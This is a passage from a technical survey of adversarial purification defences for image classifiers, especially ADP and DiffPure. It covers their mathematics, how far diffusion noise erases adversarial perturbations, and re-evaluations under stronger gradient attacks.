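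The noise level $\sigma$ had a clearer effect. At $\sigma = 0.05$, clean accuracy was 93.35% but accuracy under BPDA+EOT was only 6.08%. Accuracy under BPDA+EOT rose to 41.06% at 0.10 and 70.01% at 0.25, then stayed at 69% to 70% up to 0.40, while clean accuracy fell to 77.41%. Under the preprocessor-blind attack, accuracy was highest at $\sigma = 0.10$, at 87.13%. Tuning the defence against that weak attack would therefore have selected a noise level at which accuracy under BPDA+EOT is only 41%.

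To recover some clean accuracy, Yoon and colleagues used the length of the score to detect attacks. Attacked images usually had longer scores than natural ones, so ADP could purify images with short scores more gently. This raised clean accuracy to 95.74% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged at 69.85% under BPDA+EOT. However, the joint attacks produced images whose scores were not noticeably longer, so an attacker who knows about the detector could use them to evade it.

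### The re-test with exact gradients

Attacking ADP does not require BPDA. Croce and colleagues pointed out that the purifier consists only of forward passes through a network, so an attacker can differentiate through all of them. They ran ten steps of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD from AutoAttack, and averaged over 200 noise samples at each step. This attack cut ADP's robust accuracy from the reported 69.71% to 33.7%. ADP's clean accuracy on the 1,000 test images was 86.9%.

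The re-test needed 2,000 purification runs per image and the original attack needed 1,500, so stopping too early does not alone explain why the original evaluation failed. More averaging explains some of the difference. In the original tests, raising the number of samples from 15 to 50 lowered accuracy under BPDA from 70.01% to 67.60%. The much larger drop in the re-test suggests that the main fault was in the approximate gradient. Croce and colleagues left the step-size calculation out of their own gradient, but found that including it did not make the attack stronger.

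Later tests gave similar results. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports 33.48% robust accuracy for ADP under a full-gradient attack. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a later diffusion purifier, reports 37.65% with a larger base classifier and a 200-step attack. ADP provides some robustness, since its base classifier has none alone, but it falls well short of the 45.8% that standard adversarial training had already reached.

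The same caution applies to ADP's CIFAR-100 result. Yoon and colleagues reported 39.72% accuracy under BPDA, compared with 28.88% for an adversarially trained competitor, but BPDA had roughly doubled ADP's apparent robustness on CIFAR-10. Their certified guarantees, which use the injected noise, and their tests on common corruptions such as blur and fog do not depend on BPDA.

### Saddle points and spurious zeros

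*PurSAMERE* objects to ADP's use of the score on different grounds. Following the score leads to a point where the score is zero, but that point need not be a probable image. It could be a saddle point, where the density is highest in some directions and lowest in others. The midpoint between two equally probable images can be a saddle point, because the pulls towards them cancel. The learned score may also be zero where the true score is not, because the network is imperfect. ADP's stopping rule checks only that the score is small, so it would accept all of these points.

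The objection is sound in principle, but *PurSAMERE* does not measure how often ADP ends at such a point. ADP takes only about ten steps, so many images may never get near a zero of any kind.

Its alternative is to search near the input for an image that the denoiser reconstructs well. The search minimises the expected reconstruction error,

$$R(x;\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_z\big\|z + \sigma\, s(x + \sigma z;\sigma)\big\|^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\big\|x - \mathbb{E}[X \mid x+\sigma z]\big\|^2$$

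which is the network's denoising error at a single image $x$, with $X$ standing for the unknown clean image. For small noise and $d$ colour values, it is approximately

$$R(x;\sigma) \approx d + \sigma^2\Big(\|s(x)\|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla s(x)\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets favours points where the score is zero, as ADP does. The second adds up the curvature of the log-density over all directions. At a peak, the log-density curves downwards in every direction, so the sum is negative and the error is lower. This favours peaks over valleys but doesn't rule out saddle points. In 3,072 dimensions, the sum can still be strongly negative at a point where the log-density curves upwards in one direction and downwards in all the others.

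The method uses sharpness-aware minimisation to avoid false minima caused by errors in the network. Before each update, it moves a short distance in the direction that increases the error fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original point. A narrow minimum has high error close by, so the search tends to settle in broad minima. The method works through the 232 noise levels from largest to smallest and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the input. Each level requires two gradients, and each gradient uses four noise samples, so purifying one image takes 1,856 forward and backward passes.

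*PurSAMERE* also fixes the noise samples in advance, which makes the purifier deterministic. In its tests, the attacker knows these samples, a setting that *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced to remove the advantage of randomness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *PurSAMERE* reports 69.08% robust accuracy and 85.68% clean accuracy with a search radius of 3. A radius of 2 raises clean accuracy to 91.18% but lowers robust accuracy to 48.17%.

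These figures come from BPDA with the identity approximation, which badly overstated ADP's robustness. *PurSAMERE* explains the choice by noting that projections and iterative optimisation make the purifier hard to differentiate. But such projections have derivatives almost everywhere, so a full-gradient attack looks possible, though it would take a lot of compute. The comparison with ADP is also uneven, because the paper takes ADP's 37.65% from Li and colleagues, who used full gradients, but labels it as a BPDA result. The base classifier also trained on purified images, which may account for part of the gain. Until someone runs a stronger attack, the 69.08% figure is about as informative as ADP's original 69.71%.

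### What ADP lacked

ADP already works much like diffusion purification. It adds enough noise to swamp the perturbation, then removes the noise with a network trained as a denoiser. The main difference is that ADP's network takes only the image as input, not the noise level. During training, the network's output is divided by the noise level, $s_\theta(x,\sigma) = s_\theta(x)/\sigma$, but purification uses the undivided output $s_\theta(x)$. The network therefore gives the direction of each purification step but not its proper length, which ADP has to estimate with trial steps.

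At every step, a diffusion model's denoiser receives the image and its current noise level, and a fixed schedule determines how much noise should remain afterwards. ADP adds a known amount of noise at the start but doesn't use this amount when removing the noise.

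## DiffPure: adding noise and then removing it

DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the input, then runs a diffusion model backwards from that noise level until a clean-looking image remains. Nie and colleagues put a published diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier without training a new network. The main setting they had to choose was the diffusion timestep $t^*$, between 0 and 1, at which noising stops and denoising starts.

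### Forward noising

A diffusion model starts from a fixed recipe for turning an image gradually into noise. DiffPure uses the variance-preserving recipe from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), a paper that describes diffusion models in continuous time. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) gives the change in a quantity over a very short time, including a random part:

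$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,x\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,dw$$

Here $dw$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance $dt$, and $\beta(t)$ sets the speed. Colour values run from −1 to 1 in these models. The first term shrinks them towards zero, which is mid-grey, and the second adds noise. Because of the shrinking, the variance $v$ of a colour value across many images follows $dv/dt = \beta(t)(1-v)$, so it approaches 1 instead of growing indefinitely.

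DiffPure does not need to simulate this process. Many small Gaussian steps add up to one large one, so a single draw of noise takes the attacked image $x_a$ straight to time $t^*$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. In the usual schedule, $\beta$ rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20, which gives $\alpha(t) = e^{-0.1t - 9.95t^2}$. At $t = 1$ this is about 0.00004, so practically nothing of the image remains.

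### Reverse denoising

The forward process has an exact reverse, which needs only the score of the noisy images at each time. DiffPure uses a trained network $s_\theta(x,t)$ for this score and solves

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\big[x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w$$

from $t^*$ down to 0, so that $dt$ is negative and $\bar w$ is noise running backwards in time. A computer has to take finite steps. Nie and colleagues use the simplest method, Euler–Maruyama, with a step of $h = 0.001$:

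$$x(t-h) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)h\,\big[x(t) + 2\,s_\theta(x(t),t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)h}\;z$$

with new Gaussian noise $z$ each time. Every step evaluates the network once, so $t^* = 0.1$ takes about 100 evaluations, compared with 1,000 for generating an image from pure noise. Nie and colleagues checked that a step ten times smaller barely changed the robust accuracy.

The whole procedure for one image is therefore short:

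1. Rescale the colour values to run from −1 to 1.
2. Draw $\varepsilon$ and compute $x(t^*)$ from the closed form.
3. Apply the reverse step until $t$ reaches 0.
4. Pass the result to the base classifier.

### One CIFAR-10 image in numbers

Nie and colleagues set $t^* = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10 attacks limited to 8/255. The schedule then gives $\alpha \approx 0.896$, so the closed form multiplies the image by 0.947 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.322.

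If an attacker raises a colour value from 180 to 188 out of 255, it moves from 0.412 to 0.475 on the scale from −1 to 1, a difference of 0.063. Multiplying the attacked value by 0.947 gives 0.449. A noise draw of −0.8 then subtracts 0.258, leaving 0.192. Without the attack, the same draw would have left 0.132. The difference has shrunk only slightly, to 0.059, so forward noising does not subtract the perturbation but hides it under noise with a standard deviation more than five times as large.

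Allowing for the shrinking, this noise is about two thirds as strong as the noise ADP adds. DiffPure then removes it gradually. In the first reverse step, the score term cancels about 2% of the noise in the image, and the random term adds new noise with a standard deviation of 0.046. Because the variances of independent noises add, the total standard deviation falls only slightly, from 0.322 to 0.319. Over the whole run, the reverse steps add noise with a combined standard deviation of about 0.33, as much as the forward stage did.

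| Time $t$ | Steps left | Factor on the image | Noise in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.947 | 0.322 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.985 | 0.172 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.997 | 0.077 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.045 |

These are the noise levels that the network is trained to handle at each time. For most of the run, the noise level is larger than the perturbation. It drops below 0.063 only in about the last 15 steps, when the network determines fine detail.

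### The same model in discrete steps

Much of the literature on diffusion purifiers uses the notation of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, usually shortened to DDPM. Time is a whole number from 1 to $T = 1000$, and $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$, which rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. With $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$ and the running product $\bar\alpha_t = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$, forward noising becomes

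$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Multiplying the $\beta_t$ by 1,000 gives the continuous schedule's range of 0.1 to 20, so step 100 corresponds to $t^* = 0.1$. The product $\bar\alpha_{100}$ is 0.897, almost the same as before. The symbols are easy to confuse because Nie and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the running product, while Ho and colleagues use it for a single step.

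The DDPM network $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ predicts the noise in an image instead of the score. Its training draws a clean image, a random step and some noise, and minimises the squared error of the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\;t\big)\big\|^2$$

By Tweedie's formula the two kinds of output differ only by a known factor, $s_\theta(x_t,t) = -\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. One reverse step is

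$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big) + \sigma_t z$$

with no noise at the very last step. Ho and colleagues tried $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$ and a slightly smaller value, and found similar results. For small $\beta_t$, the factor $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ is close to $1 + \beta_t/2$. Substituting the score for the predicted noise then recovers the Euler–Maruyama step above, so the discrete and continuous versions of DiffPure are nearly the same algorithm.

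### A clean image that could explain the noisy one

Reverse denoising does more than subtract the most likely noise. With a perfect score and very small steps, its output is a random draw from $p(x \mid x(t^*))$, the distribution of clean images that could have produced the noisy image. Nie and colleagues describe the whole purifier as sampling a clean image given the attacked one:

$$p(x \mid x_a) = \int p\big(x(t^*) \mid x_a\big)\;p\big(x \mid x(t^*)\big)\;dx(t^*)$$

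The forward stage draws from the first factor, and the reverse stage from the second.

DiffPure samples one sharp image, whereas a squared-error denoiser like ADP's returns a blurred average of clean images. If the inputs are clean and the score is exact, DiffPure's outputs have the same distribution as its inputs, which suits a classifier trained only on clean images. Individual images still change, because many clean images fit the same noisy one, so DiffPure loses some accuracy on clean inputs.

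The second factor is correct only for a noisy image that started out clean. An attacked image did not, and the network has no way of telling, so whatever remains of the perturbation counts as evidence about the picture. A Gaussian example that Nie and colleagues use to check their gradients shows how much can get through. Suppose one colour value varies across clean images with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Averaged over all the random draws, the purified value is

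$$(1-f)\,\mu_0 + f\,x_a, \qquad f = \frac{\sigma_0^2\,\alpha}{1-\alpha+\sigma_0^2\,\alpha}$$

A fraction $f$ of the perturbation survives. At $t^* = 0.1$, $f$ is 8% for a value with $\sigma_0 = 0.1$ and 68% for one with $\sigma_0 = 0.5$. Langevin sampling showed the same pattern in the one-value example. Real images are not Gaussian, and their neighbouring pixels depend on one another, so these percentages don't predict how the full system behaves. They do show that good denoising can leave part of the perturbation in place.

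*DensePure* (2022) analyses the conditional distribution of a diffusion model's outputs given the attacked input, and proves that the model can recover the right clean image with high probability if the data density at that image is high enough. The analysis takes the most probable output as the purified image, whereas DiffPure draws one output at random. To get closer to the theory, *DensePure* runs the reverse process many times per image, which makes it even slower than DiffPure.

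### Langevin sampling with the same network

Langevin purifiers use the score of a single distribution throughout, while DiffPure uses a different score at each noise level. To compare the approaches fairly, Nie and colleagues built a Langevin purifier from DiffPure's own CIFAR-10 network, using only its score at $t = 0$. They treated the attacked image as a clean one plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, which leads to

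$$dx = \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(s_\theta(x,0) - \frac{x - x_a}{\sigma^2}\Big)dt + \eta\sqrt{\lambda}\,dw$$

The second term in the brackets pulls the image back towards the input. In a grid search over 96 combinations of $\sigma^2$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$, the best had $\sigma^2 = 100$, the largest value tried. At that value the pull nearly vanishes, leaving essentially ordinary Langevin sampling.

Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the Langevin version had a robust accuracy of 38.54% and DiffPure had 70.64%, with the same type of base classifier. Their clean accuracies were close, at 87.36% and 89.02%, so the Langevin version's lower robustness did not come from destroying the images.

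Nie and colleagues suggest that a score for clean images is unreliable on perturbed ones. The noise schedule supports this. At $t = 0.001$ the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so near $t = 0$ the network was trained on almost clean images. A perturbation of 0.063 is well outside that range. The paper that introduced the network also reports numerical instability at $t = 0$, and its sampler stops at $t = 0.001$. DiffPure avoids the problem by adding enough noise that the input resembles the noisy images the network was trained on.

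The amount of randomness is less likely to explain a gap this wide by itself. With the best settings, the Langevin run injects noise with a total standard deviation of about 0.32, close to what DiffPure adds in its forward stage, although DiffPure adds about as much again in its reverse stage. But the range of noise levels cannot explain the whole gap either, because a deterministic solver that passes through the same levels reached only about 40%.

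This test isolates the sampling method better than a comparison between separately built defences. It does not show that every Langevin purifier is worse. Hill and colleagues trained their EBM to keep long chains stable, whereas a diffusion network's score at $t = 0$ has had no such training. Both percentages come from AutoAttack, and a stronger attack on diffusion purifiers could change the gap.

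### SDEdit and the other purifiers of 2022

The procedure came from image editing. In *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) let a user paint coarse strokes, added noise to the painting, and ran the reverse SDE from an intermediate time to get a realistic picture with the same layout. They note that earlier SDE-based models had always started from pure noise. More noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the strokes, and starting times between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well. On DiffPure's schedule, starting at 0.3 would reduce the image's contrast to 63% and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.78. Purification can use much less noise because an attacked photograph is already almost realistic.

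Nie and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. But nobody designs brush strokes to survive the noise, whereas an attacker who knows the purifier will try to find perturbations that do. Testing DiffPure against such an attacker therefore required gradients through the whole denoising process. Nie and colleagues computed them with the adjoint method, which solves a second SDE for the gradient without storing every step.

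At least two other groups proposed nearly the same defence in 2022. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, wrote it in DDPM notation and separated out the perturbation $\delta$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The aim is to choose $t$ so that the noise swamps the adversarial perturbation but not the image. Several short rounds of noising and denoising worked better than one long round, because a later round can remove what an earlier one missed. Too many rounds made the image drift and reduced accuracy, so guidance towards the input was added.

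Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2022), in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models*, noised CIFAR-10 images to step 140 of 1,000. Their reverse process first estimates the clean image,

$$\tilde x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

and then adds back the right amount of noise for a lower level $s$, partly the predicted noise and partly new:

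$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\tilde x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s-\sigma_t^2}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z$$

The level $s$ can be more than one level down. By moving ten levels at a time, Blau and colleagues needed only 14 network evaluations, few enough to differentiate through directly, though the attack still used eight graphics processors. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) credits Nie and colleagues with first using the forward and reverse processes for purification, and describes Blau and colleagues' work as a very similar idea from the same time.

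Blau and colleagues illustrated the idea with two classes of two-dimensional points, for which they could calculate the score exactly. An ordinary network separated the classes perfectly, but its decision boundary ran very close to some of the points. Noising and denoising each point before classification moved the boundary away from the data, so a small perturbation no longer changed the predicted label. However, the points formed well-separated clusters, while classes of real images may lie much closer together.

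They also compared their purifier with ADP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Attack | ADP | Blau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 86.39 | 86.28 |
| Preprocessor-blind | 80.49 | 82.33 |
| BPDA+EOT | 44.79 | 77.65 |
| Full-gradient PGD | 31.42 | 63.40 |

The diffusion purifier and ADP have nearly the same accuracy under the preprocessor-blind attack, but the diffusion purifier is twice as accurate under the full-gradient attack. Blau and colleagues attribute this difference to the diffusion purifier adding fresh noise at every step, while ADP adds noise only at the start. Their comparison does not isolate this factor, because the networks and the amounts of noise also differ.

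When Blau and colleagues added EOT to the full-gradient attack, their purifier's score fell from 63.40% to 51.05%. This is below the 54.23% they measured for standard adversarial training and nearly 20 points below the 70.64% reported for DiffPure, an almost identical algorithm. The purifiers differ in the number of steps and in $t^*$, but the attacks also differ, and Blau and colleagues' own results vary with the test. In a separate experiment on the first 1,000 test images, under an attack with the same name, the 14-step purifier scored 61.54% and a 140-step version 64.14%. Sampling error on 1,000 images is under two points, so some undescribed difference in the attack probably accounts for most of the ten-point gap between 51.05% and 61.54%. The experiment does suggest that skipping steps lowers robustness only slightly.

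### Ready-made networks

DiffPure uses a different public diffusion model for each dataset. The CIFAR-10 network comes from the paper that introduced the continuous-time equations. For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues used a model from OpenAI's Guided Diffusion project that is unconditional, meaning it generates images without being given a class. For CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, they used a DDPM network distributed with the SDEdit code. The instructions for their released code tell users to download these models and run the tests, with no training stage.

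The same ImageNet purifier worked with two convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer, even though the usual adversarial training recipes need changes for vision transformers. A different kind of image needs a different diffusion model, because a model trained on faces hasn't learned what clean street scenes look like. Public weights also help the attacker, who can download the same diffusion model and compute gradients through it.

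Later purifiers build on this scheme by changing one of its stages. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) replaces the Gaussian noise with noise from a trained network and makes the denoising stage optional. In a preliminary test on voice recordings, adding noise without removing it had provided most of the robustness of the full procedure.

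## Does added noise erase the perturbation?

Nie and colleagues explain DiffPure's robustness by the forward noise. In their account an adversarial perturbation is a small local structure, and the growing noise washes it out before denoising begins. *Purify++* (2023), a later paper on improving diffusion purifiers, likewise describes noising the image until the noise swamps the perturbation. The argument has three premises:

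1. Noising brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images.
2. At $t^*$ the two distributions are close enough for the difference not to matter.
3. Denoising from there returns a clean image of the right class.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions approach each other. Their proof doesn't establish the other two premises, which are the weakest parts of the argument.

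### Why the distributions approach each other

Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to time $t$, and $q_t$ that of attacked images. The theorem measures the gap between them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = \int p_t(x)\,\log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}\,dx$$

This divergence is the average, over noised clean images, of the logarithm of the ratio between each image's probability under $p_t$ and its probability under $q_t$. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

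Nie and colleagues show that it never increases as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Both distributions evolve under the same SDE, with the same drift and the same noise strength $g(t)$. The Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes under an SDE, gives the rate of change of each one. After an integration by parts the drift cancels and only the noise contributes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,g^2(t)\int p_t(x)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\|^2dx$$

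The integral is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the two scores. It is positive unless the two distributions are equal, so the KL divergence keeps falling as long as they differ. In DiffPure, $g^2(t)$ is the schedule's $\beta(t)$. The proof assumes smooth densities that decay quickly far from the origin.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, a paper on a purifier that repeats short rounds of noising and denoising, prove the same result for discrete steps. They split the divergence between two noising processes, taken over the pair $(x_t, x_{t+1})$, in two ways. Starting from $x_t$, the next noising step is identical in both processes and adds nothing. Starting from $x_{t+1}$, there is an extra term for how differently the two processes would reconstruct the earlier image:

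$$D_t = D_{t+1} + \mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}\big(q^{(1)}(x_t\mid x_{t+1})\,\|\,q^{(2)}(x_t\mid x_{t+1})\big) \;\ge\; D_{t+1}$$

Zollicoffer and colleagues state the theorem for any two starting distributions, so it also implies that photographs of cats and photographs of dogs become more alike at every step. The theorem therefore applies to an image's content as well as to the attack on it, and doesn't establish that the attack disappears first.

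### How close they are at t* = 0.1

Nie and colleagues infer from the theorem that some smallest $t^*$ brings the divergence below a chosen level $\varepsilon$. That is true, because almost nothing of either image remains at $t = 1$. But the theorem doesn't give the $\varepsilon$ at which a classifier is safe, or the $t^*$ that reaches it.

A worked calculation, not a measurement, gives a sense of scale. Take one CIFAR-10 image $x$ and a copy in which every colour value has moved by 8/255, up or down in any pattern. On the scale from −1 to 1 each shift is 0.063, and the squared length of the whole shift $\delta$ is about 12.1. Noising turns the two images into two bell curves with the same variance, $1-\alpha$, centred on $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x$ and $\sqrt{\alpha}\,(x+\delta)$. With $\alpha = 0.896$ at $t^* = 0.1$, the divergence between them is

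$$\frac{\alpha\,\|\delta\|^2}{2(1-\alpha)} = \frac{0.896 \times 12.1}{2 \times 0.104} \approx 52 \text{ nats}$$

Each colour value contributes only 0.017 nats to the divergence. Someone guessing from a single noisy value which version it came from would be right 54% of the time, but someone who saw all 3,072 values and knew both candidate images would be wrong about once in six million guesses. The noise is independent across values, so it averages out over the image while evidence of the perturbation accumulates. Reducing the divergence to 1 nat would require a $t^*$ of about 0.44, at which the image keeps 38% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.93.

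However, 52 nats is only an upper bound on the divergence between the two populations of images, and the actual divergence could be far smaller. A purifier doesn't have access to the original image, so what looks like a shifted picture of one cat could equally be an unshifted picture of a slightly different cat. Averaging over all the possible originals can only lower the divergence.

The difference between the clean and attacked distributions also has to be small within each class. If an attacker could replace every picture of a cat with one of a dog and vice versa, and there were equal numbers of each, the overall distribution would not change, but the classifier would get every label wrong. Nie and colleagues state their theorem for all images together, but it holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to clean and attacked images of cats alone.

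Applied to each class separately, the theorem could support a guarantee on accuracy. Pinsker's inequality limits how differently any procedure can behave on two distributions with divergence $D$. Whatever the denoiser and the classifier do afterwards, their accuracy on attacked cat images can't differ from their accuracy on clean ones by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 nats would limit the loss of accuracy to 10 percentage points.

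The same inequality also gives a minimum divergence for a measured loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 89.26% on clean images and 55.96% under a 20-step PGD attack that averaged ten gradients per step. If they scored the attacked images on fresh random draws, this 33-point loss means that the divergence after noising, averaged over the classes, was at least $2 \times 0.333^2 \approx 0.22$ nats. The true value could be anywhere from 0.22 to 52 nats. Even 0.22 nats is more than ten times the maximum that would guarantee a loss of no more than 10 points, so for this attack the distributions were not close enough at DiffPure's own setting.

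### What denoising keeps

The last premise can fail even if the diffusion model is perfect. In the earlier one-value Gaussian example, 8% of a perturbation survived DiffPure when the variance of clean images was 0.01, and 68% survived when it was 0.25. The same formula holds for any direction in the space of images, such as overall brightness or a fine checkerboard pattern. The denoiser removes nearly all deviation from the average as noise in directions where real images hardly vary, but keeps most of it in directions where they vary a lot.

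The purifier scales the image's own deviation from the average by the same factor, and the sampler then adds random detail to restore the usual amount of variation. The purifier therefore keeps only what resembles the data, so an attacker benefits from imitating natural variation.

The attacker gains more when fewer directions carry the natural variation. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite estimates that images from CIFAR-100 vary in about 30 independent ways and those from ImageNet in about 45. In a Gaussian model with 40 directions of variance 0.25 and 3,032 of variance 0.01, a random perturbation spreads over all of them and keeps 11% of its length, while one confined to the 40 high-variance directions keeps 68%. The percentages are illustrative, but a test with random noise would badly underestimate how much of an attacker's perturbation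 can survive.

### Purified images move away from the originals

Nie and colleagues wrote that some purified face images "match the clean images". Liu and Wei tested the stronger reading of this, that purification moves an attacked image closer to its original. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255, purified them with 100 steps, and measured each image's distance to the clean image before and after purification. One variant skipped the forward noise and ran only the reverse process. Another kept the forward noise but used DDIM, a reverse process that adds no noise of its own.

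| Purifier | $\ell_2$ distance | Largest change to a value | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and reverse (DDPM) | 1.08 → 3.64 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Reverse only | 1.15 → 3.08 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| Forward, then DDIM | 1.08 → 2.81 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and is 1 for identical images. By every measure, the purified image was further from the original than the attacked image was. On ImageNet, with attacks limited to 4/255, purification increased the $\ell_2$ distance to the original from about 3.5 to 17.7.

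These figures show that the purifier does not subtract the perturbation and return the original. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it erases the perturbation, because harmless random noise with an $\ell_2$ length of 1.0 also left the purified image 3.6 from the original. The purifier samples one of the many images that fit the noisy input, and that sample is very unlikely to be the original. Zollicoffer and colleagues derive a lower bound on the distance between the purified image and the original from the error of the best possible denoiser minus the length of the perturbation. The bound grows with the amount of noise added during purification, since no denoiser can recover detail that the noise has destroyed. Purification brought images closer to the original only when the disturbance was much larger. For random noise of length 8.0, for instance, it reduced the distance to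 5.3.

Nie and colleagues also give an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the original. This bound grows with $t^*$, so neither bound predicts that the two images will match. The distance alone also doesn't show whether purification worked, because an image can move far and keep its class, or stay close and retain the adversarial perturbation.

Liu and Wei also tested whether purification works by making the attacked images, as a population, more like clean ones. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images as a neural network represents them. Purification lowered the FID, but in the reverse-only purifier, going from 20 steps to 150 worsened it from 0.150 to 0.201 while raising robust accuracy from 3.5% to 43.0% against an attacker who knew the random draws. This undermines FID as an explanation of robustness,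 but it doesn't test the KL theorem directly, because the theorem concerns noisy images before denoising and FID compares finished ones.

### Where a perturbation shrinks

A better way to see what happens to a perturbation is to purify an image with and without it, using the same random draws, and compare the results. The forward noise is then the same in both runs and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so forward noising shrinks the difference by only about 5% at $t^* = 0.1$.

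Liu and Wei made this comparison with small random perturbations and found that about 23% of the length remained after the whole procedure. Nearly all the shrinking therefore happened during denoising. They attribute this to the learned score, which generally points inwards from neighbouring images, so each reverse step pulls them together. The pull is strong in directions where natural images hardly vary and weak where they vary more. When they followed a random perturbation step by step through a trained network, it shrank quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as the unnatural part disappeared and the natural-looking part remained. The Gaussian formula predicts this pattern.

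The variant with no forward noise left about 20% of the perturbation, less than the full procedure did. It was also more robust, with 34.9% accuracy compared with 23.7% for the full procedure when the attacker knew the random draws. If purification worked mainly by erasing the perturbation with forward noise, removing that noise should have made it less effective. COUP, a later purifier with classifier guidance, also omits forward noising.

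Liu and Wei roughly predicted these accuracies from how much the purifier shrinks random perturbations and how large a perturbation the base classifier tolerates. Their predictions were 26.0% for the full procedure and 40.9% for reverse-only, both somewhat too high. One likely reason is that an attacker can choose perturbations in the directions that the purifier shrinks least.

Work on a wider range of purifiers also suggests that they seldom undo a perturbation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, mapped the responses of purifiers ranging from simple blurring and JPEG compression to DiffPure. They purified each image ten times and averaged the results to get a baseline. Then they added five different patterns of random noise, at plus or minus 16/255 per colour value, and recorded how far the averaged output moved from the baseline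 at each point. They sorted the points into three groups:

- **Purified:** the output stayed within 2/255 of the baseline for all five patterns.
- **Smooth:** it always moved further than that, and always in the same direction, although the added noise had gone both ways.
- **Sensitive:** everything else, where the output still depended on the perturbation.

Many points were smooth and fewer were purified. Wang and colleagues conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation to recover the original input, and mostly smooths or redirects it.

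The maps support this only in part. Their baseline is a purified image, so they measure only whether the output is stable. Liu and Wei's distances are better evidence of whether it matches the original. Randomness may also partly explain the "smooth" label. A distance of 17.7 on ImageNet corresponds to about 10/255 per colour value. If most of that is random, as it was on CIFAR-10, an average of ten runs is still uncertain by about 3/255, which is more than the threshold. All five comparisons share one baseline, so an error in it shifts all five the same way, which looks like smoothing. The noise was also random, whereas an attacker would have chosen it.

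### What defenders of the theorem can reply

The strongest evidence for the noise argument comes from perturbations that were not designed to survive added noise. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 classifier alone, which reduced its accuracy to zero. When they passed the attacked images through DiffPure, accuracy was 89.58%, no lower than DiffPure's 89.02% on clean images. Wang and colleagues found much the same on an ImageNet-type dataset with a perturbation limit of 4/255, where DiffPure misclassified 4.8% of clean images and 6.0% of images attacked without regard to the purifier. For such perturbations, the argument's conclusion holds almost perfectly, even if denoising accounts for most of the effect.

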